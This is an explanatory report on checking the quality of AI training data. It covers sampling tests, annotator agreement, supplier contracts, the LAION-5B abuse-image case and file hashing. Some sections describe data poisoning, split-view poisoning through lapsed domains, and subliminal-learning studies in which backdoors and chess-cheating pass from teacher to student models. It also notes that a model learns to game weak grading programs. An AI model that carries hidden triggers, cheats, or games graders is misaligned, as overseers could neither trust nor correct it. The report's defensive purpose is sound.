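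Passing the human check also doesn't show that the defect rate is below 4%. A dataset with exactly 4% defects would pass about half the time, one with 4.5% about 7% of the time, and one with 5% about 0.2% of the time. A provider that wants 95% confidence of being under 4% needs to find a defect rate of no more than about 3.5% in its sample. The 5% limit for sources is harder to interpret because neither document sets a sample size for it. If a provider checks 100 pages from a website and five are bad, the true share of bad pages could be from about 1% to 10%.

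The pass mark is higher for machines than for people, perhaps because keywords and classifiers miss violations that a person would notice. The machine check covers far more data. A 10% sample of 100 million documents would almost certainly include some of the 250 poisoned ones, about 25 on average. But a program that checks for listed risks would probably not flag a poisoned document that contains none of them.

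### Whether annotators agree

A dataset's labels need their own checks. For labels that teach a model to be safe, GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least one reviewer to approve every item. For other labels, people must check a sample from each batch. If they find inaccuracies, the provider must have the batch annotated again.

Where no biopsy or other outside evidence can settle the right label, a common approach is to have two people label the same items and count how often they agree. That count can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 chatbot answers into "safe" and "unsafe":

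| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 850 | 50 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 50 | 50 |

They agree on 900 answers, or 90%. But each calls 90% of the answers safe, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

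Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both annotators would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had called half the answers safe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

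The lower figure is fairer because a safety dataset exists mainly to identify unsafe answers, and the annotators agree poorly on those. In the table, the first annotator called 100 answers unsafe, and the second agreed on only 50 of them.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, so values from datasets with different label proportions are hard to compare. For this reason, it is best to publish the full table of the annotators' labels as well. Kappa measures only agreement, so two annotators who follow the same mistaken instructions will have a high kappa even though their labels are wrong.

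### Finding wrong labels with a model

Double annotation is expensive for a large dataset. Confident learning uses a model to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people can check those first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, use it to predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction. The classifier has then never trained on the label it is helping to check.
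2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "unsafe" is the average probability of "unsafe" that the classifier gives to items that annotators labelled unsafe.
3. Find the labels whose thresholds each item reaches. If an item reaches more than one, take the label with the highest probability, and treat it as the item's likely true label.
4. Count the items in a table of given labels against likely true labels. Scale the counts to match the number of items with each given label, and estimate the share of wrong labels from the cells where the two differ.
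5. Rank the suspicious items, then remove them or send them to people for review.

Separate thresholds matter when a classifier's average confidence differs between labels. Suppose the average, which serves as the threshold, is 0.95 for "safe" and 0.60 for "unsafe". The method flags an answer labelled "safe" as a suspected error if the classifier gives it a 0.65 probability of being unsafe, because 0.65 is above the "unsafe" threshold. It does not flag an answer labelled "unsafe" with a 0.90 probability of being safe, because 0.90 is below the "safe" threshold. A simpler method that flagged every answer whose label differed from the classifier's most probable label would have flagged both.

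The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", and the method handles that well. The assumption holds less well if annotators mislabel melanoma mainly on darker skin, because the chance of error then also depends on the image. If most labels for some kind of item are wrong in the same way, the classifier will learn the error and the method won't flag those labels. The method also needs a fixed set of possible labels, so it can't be used to assess the long written answers that Katya produced for Mercor.

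In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They then paid five people to check each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches), with ImageNet at nearly 6%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items that the method had not flagged.

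On average, people confirmed label errors in only 51% of the flagged items. They confirmed 82 out of 93 in a set of newsgroup posts but only 15 out of 100 in MNIST. Many of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. A developer who deleted every flagged item would lose many such examples, which are often the most useful for training a model.

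Correcting the label errors in ImageNet did not change how models ranked. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a smaller model would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled test images were six percentage points higher. The larger model was better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes, which counted as correct under the original labels.

### Trial training

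Even careful readers are poor at predicting which text will make a good language model. Li, Fang and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of only limited use for choosing training data. They also found, surprisingly, that choosing pages that many other pages link to made the data worse, and that adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved three weaker web datasets but lowered the average score of their best one.

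Developers compare datasets by training a small model, often called a proxy model, on each. They keep the model's design, the training settings and the amount of text the same, then rank the datasets by how well the resulting models perform. DataComp-LM turned this method into a public competition for models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It gave researchers 240 trillion tokens of web text, standard training code and 53 tests. One training run took about 26 hours of computing on one high-end chip at the smallest scale and 7,300 hours at the largest.

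The small runs were good predictors of the large model's results. Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, and correlated the results at each smaller scale with those for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.838 for the smallest models, 0.956 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.982 at 2.8 billion (1 would be a perfect match).

To compare versions of the FineWeb dataset, Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each version, using different random samples of its text and different random starting points. They averaged the scores because a version could otherwise appear better by luck. They used only tests on which scores varied little between runs, rose fairly steadily during training and were better than chance, since scores on a test that is too hard for a small model don't show which data is better. In total, they trained more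 than 70 models, which took about 80,000 chip-hours.

### When small-scale rankings fail

More recent experiments have found the rankings less dependable. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes and with three random starting points for each combination. They compared every pair of datasets at different model sizes. In about 80% of the 300 pairs, the dataset that was better for a model of 150 million parameters was also better for a model of one billion, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

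The result depended heavily on the test. Some school-science questions gave reliable rankings with a tiny fraction of the computing, while a set of yes-or-no questions was hardly predictable. Recording the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer worked better than just marking the answer right or wrong. Extrapolating from several small sizes took more computing but did no better than ranking at one size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in data mostly affect small and large models alike, but that models about 370 times smaller than the target predicted poorly.

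*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness in the standard method, which uses identical training settings for every dataset. Each dataset has its own best settings, and the engineers who train the final model will look for them. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on DataComp-LM's best dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

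A simplified model of one training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in a model's loss on the test text is roughly:

Δ ≈ −aη + bη²

The first term reflects how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and the second reflects the harm from overshooting. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4 for one dataset, while *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1 for another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset reduces the loss more, by 0.0096 compared with 0.0079. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second reduces it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.06.

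When the learning rate is tiny, the overshooting term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on *a* alone. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the settings of the larger models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at low rates.

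This correction is useful and takes little extra compute, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on models of up to one billion parameters that saw each document once. Training at a low learning rate mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text, so the choice of test text matters even more than usual. Their results contradict DataComp-LM's less than they seem to. DataComp-LM's high correlations came from comparing ten quite different selection methods, and datasets that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank. Two versions of one dataset that differ only in how strictly they were deduplicated are much harder to rank.

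### How much filtering a larger model needs

The best dataset may depend on the size of the final training run. Researchers measure that size in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to test questions and compared different cut-offs. Keeping the top 3% of the data worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³. A developer who used small runs to choose a filter would then throw away too much data for the final one.

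The evidence for that trend is mixed. The largest models behind those scaling estimates used 10²² FLOPs, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a different kind of quality filter and finds no clear trend after accounting for random variation between runs.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether large models need filtering at all. They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each, with many passes over the same text. For a model of 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions seemed certain to stay ahead of the raw text. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped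 the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Few developers should abandon their filters yet. Raw text beat filtered text only after long training on a limited supply of data, and the compute needed grew steeply with the size of the sample. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most ten billion tokens. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that experiments on small models cannot establish that their results hold at larger scales. A developer choosing between two datasets with similar results should therefore repeat the comparison on a larger model before committing to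 the full run.

Models that tolerate junk in their training data can still learn convincing falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error. They think such text is rare in Common Crawl. When they had a language model classify documents on four exam subjects, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. A few hundred false documents would barely change their main measure, which was average loss over large bodies of text.

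## Checking data from suppliers, annotators and the open web

Measuring a dataset shows what it contains, but not who made it or whether they had the right to share it. Developers write very little of their training data themselves, so they also have to decide how far to trust other people's work. They have to test data more on arrival when they can demand less from its source in advance. A commercial supplier will sign a contract and an annotator will follow instructions, but the millions of people whose pages end up in a web crawl have made no agreement with the developer.

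### Contracts with suppliers

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 5259-3, the part of the data quality series on management, covers supply chains. The clause is a single page and contains an objective, requirements and recommendations, and work products (the documents or other results the work should produce).

The standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines two terms that are useful to anyone writing a contract. It takes "development interface agreement" from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. In such an agreement, customer and supplier set out who will do what, what evidence they will review and what they will exchange. A "data quality claim" is a statement of how far data satisfy a requirement. A supplier might claim that 98% of its answers are correct, and the agreement would require it to hand over the review records behind that figure.

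The standard covers the management process and leaves out detailed methods and metrics. A supplier could therefore run an orderly process and still deliver data that a particular buyer can't use. Buyers need to put their own thresholds in the contract, along with terms such as these:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of origin | State who or what produced each item, when, from what material and under what licence, and whether a model helped | Trace a few items back to their authors, because the disclosure may be wrong |
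| Right to audit | Open its instructions, review records and subcontractors to inspection | Repeat the audit, because practices can change the week after |
| Notice of changes | Give warning before it changes its workforce, instructions, subcontractors or software | Compare new batches with old ones, because suppliers may not notice every change |
| Replacement of failed batches | Supply new data, or a refund, if a batch fails the agreed inspection | Check that the replacement really is new |

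Disclosure of origin is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Suppliers don't want buyers to hire their experts directly, and the experts have a right to privacy. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to give each worker a permanent code and attach it to everything that worker produces. If a worker turns out to be careless or dishonest, the buyer can remove all of their work without knowing their name.

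### Inspecting each batch

A good first delivery is weak evidence about the tenth, because the people doing the work may have changed. Suppose a buyer draws 150 question-and-answer pairs at random from each large batch, has an expert check them, and accepts the batch if no more than three are wrong. If *p* is the true share of wrong pairs, the chance of accepting the batch is:

P = Σ C(150, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

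Here C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 150. A batch passes 94% of the time if its error rate is 1%, 34% of the time if it is 3%, and about 5% of the time if it is 5%. Both sides can calculate these figures before signing, which helps avoid arguments later.

The calculation assumes each batch gets one try. If a supplier keeps sending back the same batch with 5% errors and the buyer draws a new sample each time, the batch has about a 16% chance of passing within three tries. The buyer should therefore keep a copy of every rejected batch for comparison. It should also draw the sample itself, and search each delivery for items that repeat earlier batches or come from public tests. Japan AISI has two more checks for external data, one for personal information the buyer did not want and one for synthetic data not labelled as synthetic.

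Expert answers need a stricter check than a quick read, because readers tend to agree with a fluent answer once they have seen it. It is safer to have a second expert answer the question before seeing the first answer, and then compare the two.

Some suppliers sell training tasks instead. A task consists of an instruction, a place to carry it out, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website, and a program that grades the model's attempt. The grading program deserves the most testing, because the model will learn to do whatever earns a high score. A buyer can run a correct solution through it, then an empty one, then one that looks right but isn't. If the empty solution passes, training on the task will reward the model for doing nothing.

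### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026 Mercor, the supplier that hired Katya, had a data breach that no inspection of delivered files would have caught. It exposed sensitive information about Mercor's contractors, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). At least seven class actions followed. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* links the breach to compromised updates of LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to language models.

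Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The Next Web (2026) points out that when competing developers share a supplier, one breach can expose them all, and that details of how a developer trains its models may be worth more to a rival than the data. Mercor recovered quickly. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion.

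The breach reportedly exposed confidential data, but an intruder who can copy training data may also be able to change it. A buyer needs to know when the intruder got in and which batches the supplier held at the time. If the supplier recorded hashes or signatures of those batches before the break-in, the buyer can check whether anyone altered them. Without such records, quarantining the batches would be prudent. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report security incidents promptly, including those at its own software suppliers.

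One of the lawsuits alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that other companies might own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the ownership allegation were true, buyers could have received accurate, well-written answers that Mercor had no right to sell, and they would have found this out only by asking where the answers came from.

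### Hidden questions and overlapping work

Someone has to check annotators' work, whether they work for a supplier or for the developer. ISO/IEC 5259-3 calls for organisations to keep records of people's training, experience and proficiency in the skills they need. These records help organisations decide whom to assign, but a qualified doctor can still rush through a batch of labels.

Gold questions, which are items with known answers, test the work itself. The developer mixes them in with ordinary items so that annotators can't tell which they are. Using more questions separates careful annotators from careless ones more reliably. Suppose a careful annotator labels 95% of items correctly, a careless one labels 70% correctly, and the pass mark is nine out of ten. The careful annotator passes 91% of the time and the careless one 15%. With 30 questions and a pass mark of 26, the figures are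 98% and 3%. A manager who dismisses people after ten questions will therefore lose some careful annotators and keep some careless ones.

Gold questions tend to be easy, because developers pick items with answers that nobody disputes. Annotators also talk to each other, so a question that stays in use for months becomes known among them. Writing tasks, such as essays and explanations, have no single right answer to check against. For these, a developer can instead test the reviewers by adding answers with known flaws to their queue and counting how many they catch.

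Having several annotators label the same items helps measure agreement, and it also allows a majority vote to correct individual mistakes. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Labeling a whole dataset three times is rarely worth triple the cost, but an overlap of perhaps a tenth of the items is enough to show which annotators disagree with their colleagues unusually often. Some of these annotators will be careless, but others will be the only ones who understood the question, so someone should read the disputed items before judging them.

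Neither control is much use against a malicious annotator, who can label the gold questions correctly and poison only a few of the other items. Finding the poisoned items requires detectors designed for that purpose.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Majority voting fails when the mistakes aren't independent, for example when all three annotators paste the item into the same chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise model-written summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

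*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger study by the same researchers and others, tested ways to reduce workers' use of language models. About 30% of workers used a model when the instructions did not mention the subject. Asking workers not to use one and making it inconvenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half. The model-written summaries were of high quality but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use a model, the summaries included fewer of the important keywords. A developer who wants only correct summaries might therefore accept the model's help, but one who wants to know what people think, or how differently they write, isn't getting the human data it is paying for.

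Both studies covered low-paid work on short texts, so their percentages may not apply to lawyers paid $400 an hour. They also date from 2023. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so they are more tempting to use and their output is probably harder to detect.

Classifiers for model-written text make too many mistakes on single short answers to justify accusing anyone. They are more useful for comparing groups, for example to show that one team's answers became much more alike in March. Recordings of keystrokes or screens are better evidence, but they intrude on workers and are dangerous to store, as the Mercor breach showed. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI, another large data supplier, spied on the people who train AI for it. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking the supplier for the results of its checks instead of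 the recordings. Allowing some use of models if workers declare it may also bring more honest answers than an unenforceable ban.

### Licences on open datasets

An open dataset usually comes without a contract or anyone to complain to. The developer's only information about it is the published documentation, which is often wrong.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning (Longpre et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The auditors traced each dataset to its original creators and recorded the licence they had chosen. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the audit reduced that share to about 30%. More than half of the licences the sites did give were wrong, and the correct licence was often stricter.

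Such errors arise easily when people repackage data. For example, someone might combine forty datasets, upload them with a little code and choose a permissive licence for the code. The next person assumes that this licence covers everything in the folder, including a dataset whose creators allowed only non-commercial research. Reading the examples won't reveal the mistake, so a developer has to trace each dataset to its original publication, as the auditors did. Even then, the creators' licence may not cover text they copied from elsewhere.

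Web crawls come with even less permission. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may copy. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same initiative examined C4, a widely used collection of English web text from 2019. By 2024, owners had closed about 5% of its text to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources, mostly within a single year. Copies of C4 still include those pages, so a developer who wants to respect the owners' wishes has to check current restrictions, not those from the time of the crawl.

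### Illegal images in LAION-5B

An open dataset can have problems beyond its labels and licences. In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with its accompanying text. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

LAION had used one program to drop images that did not match their text and another to estimate how likely each image was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. It published this estimate beside each image's link and left users to decide what to filter out. Neither program compared the images with records of known illegal material.

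In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not download the dataset and look. Thiel first submitted the links with the highest unsafe scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel then looked for similar images elsewhere in the dataset. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The real number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported.

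About one in 1.8 million entries was suspect, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had a 0.2% chance of including any. LAION's own unsafe score was a useful first check, since it helped Thiel narrow the search, but it needed a second check after it. PhotoDNA, which online services had been using for more than a decade, could have been that check.

LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. To find harmful links without anyone viewing the images, LAION compared its links and image fingerprints with lists from child-protection organisations, including the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. It removed 2,236 links, among them the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. It could not recall the copies that other people had already downloaded, or the models they had trained.

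Developers who use an open image dataset should therefore run this comparison themselves before they download the images, through an organisation with the legal authority to hold such lists. They should also keep checking for updates from the dataset's maintainers, since anyone who downloaded LAION-5B in 2022 and never checked again would have missed its withdrawal.

### Traits that pass from model to model

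Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Such text is cheap to produce, and programs can screen it for errors and unwanted subjects. But screening the content may not be enough, because a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data that appear unrelated to it, as Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Clarke and colleagues relied on this effect when they used lists of numbers to make a model answer in German.

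In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned this trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

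Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for the effect. Suppose that student and teacher start with the same internal numbers, and that learning to love owls moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If J is the matrix that describes how the output changes with each internal number, the two outputs differ by about JΔ_T. One training step on the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by:

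Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Multiplying the two movements together shows how far they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so whatever the input, the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer. The argument holds for a single small step and requires both models to start from the same point. If they start from different points, the same change to their internal numbers could affect them quite differently.

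Natural language can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. Gisler and colleagues asked a teacher model that preferred dolphins to paraphrase a thousand sentences on other subjects, and used a second model to discard unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the remaining paraphrases made the student 19.1 points more likely to name the dolphin than training on a neutral model's paraphrases did. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, weak for two others and not statistically significant for the owl.

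More serious behaviour can also pass from teacher models to student models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the others. In another test, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

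Both results came from training the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Buyers of a finished dataset receive only the text, which carries a weaker signal. Using text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 50 times as many number sequences to pass on the French backdoor, and the rate peaked at 17%. They say their experiments prove that such transfer is possible, but they do not claim that it happens in commercial training.

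### How much a shared base matters

If traits passed only between copies of one model, a developer could avoid the problem by buying text from a different model family. Several experiments support this approach. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models in tests with three animals. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters. Training on its answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but did not improve a Nemotron model's.

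Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that the rule has exceptions. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences, under many settings, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain in those cases.

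| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting numbers but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred but was usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest transfer often came after training so long that the student's general language ability declined. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

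Changing the training method isn't a dependable safeguard either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's parameters.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could find and delete the responsible examples, using methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The best method worked well for a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, where training on the lowest-ranked examples produced hardly any of the effect. It worked less well for elephants, and on an OLMo model the rankings of whole examples were mostly no better than noise. The methods also need a description of the unwanted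 behaviour, which a buyer who doesn't suspect anything specific won't have.

Controlling which model writes the data is more practical. A developer should require the supplier to name the model and version, and to disclose any fine-tuning and standing instructions. It should also prefer a generator from a different family to the model it is training, though this only reduces the risk. If the two must share a base model, as when a model writes data for its own successor, Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly for unwanted traits. That works for traits that show up in ordinary use, but it can miss traits that only certain prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' teacher models answered in English to every test prompt without a woman's name, so a tester who never included one would have approved them.

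## Recording where data came from and proving they have not changed

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in March and trains on them in September. A provenance record can show that a particular supplier's medical team wrote the pairs. Because it can't show that the files on the disk are still the ones the team delivered, the developer also needs a cryptographic check, which can show that the files haven't changed since March but not who wrote them or whether they were any good.

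### Hashes

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Adding a single full stop to a sentence changes the hash completely:

| Text | First eight characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
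| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

To swap a file for a different one with the same hash, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits.

To check a file, the developer records its hash on delivery, computes the hash again before training and compares the two. Digital Corpora's *SHA2-256 and SHA3-256* explains that the repository, which holds data for forensics research, lists hashes beside its downloads. Checking against a listed hash catches a corrupted download, but not tampering by an intruder who could change both the file and the listing. Developers should therefore keep hashes where the people who can edit the data cannot reach them.

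### One altered file among a million

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many files into one. For a dataset of 1,048,576 files, it works like this:

1. Hash every file.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 524,288 new hashes.
3. Repeat. Each round halves the number of hashes, so after 20 rounds only one is left, the root.

The root depends on every file. If someone changes one word in file 700,001, that file's hash changes, then the hash of the pair it belongs to, and so on up to the root. In all, 21 of the tree's roughly 2.1 million hashes change. When the developer rebuilds the tree before training, the new root doesn't match the recorded one.

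The developer can then find the altered file by comparing the new tree with the stored one, starting just below the root. The hash covering files 1 to 524,288 matches, so the change is in the other half. One level down, the mismatch is in files 524,289 to 786,432. After 20 steps, only file 700,001 is left.

Rebuilding the tree still means reading every file. But someone who has only the root can check a single file without the rest of the dataset, using 20 other hashes from the tree. These hashes take up 640 bytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for a full list of file hashes.

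### Digital signatures

A matching root doesn't tell the buyer who approved the data. For that, the supplier signs the root:

1. The supplier creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. It computes the root and runs a signing program on the root and the private key. The output is the signature.
3. The buyer recomputes the root from the delivered files, then runs a checking program on the root, the signature and the public key. The check fails if any file has changed or if someone signed with a different private key.
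4. The buyer confirms that the public key really belongs to the supplier, usually through a certificate from an organisation that both trust.

Poisoned data can have a valid signature, because a signature proves only that the signer had the private key. If Clarke and colleagues had signed their poisoned bird-name examples, every check would have passed. Anyone who steals a supplier's private key can also sign as that supplier.

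A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is the right version. If a colleague overwrites an approved file with an earlier draft that the supplier also signed, the draft will pass the check. The reviewer therefore has to record the root of the approved version and compare the file's root against it.

### Datasets made of links

Many large image datasets, such as LAION-5B, are lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and could breach privacy or copyright. Each developer downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the curators compiled the list, and some images may have changed by then even if the list has not.

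Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call exploiting this gap split-view poisoning. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls what its old addresses return. The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted the images on domains that no longer existed, then worked out how many of those images an attacker with $1,000 could control. The table shows six of the datasets.

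| Dataset | Released | Images | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
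| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. Older datasets generally had more lapsed domains, but even new datasets had some. COYO-700M's curators took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

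To count downloads, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests for missing images, and returned only an error message. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images could do harm. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset per target, and trained an image model on it. For 60% of the targets, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had planned. In a second test with ten harmless pictures, a safety filter wrongly flagged about 90% of them as indecent. Each test had only ten targets, but the attack worked without changing the captions, which a domain owner can't edit.

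Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, only one had changed owners and begun to return visibly different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked such checks.

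### Why harmless changes fail the check

To prevent split-view poisoning, the curator can hash each image when first collecting it and publish the hashes with the list. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This works as long as the curator's copy was clean, but it also discards a lot of good data.

Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million images of CC-3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often compress, crop or resize their images, or upload sharper versions. These edits change the file's bytes, and therefore its hash, even though a person sees the same picture.

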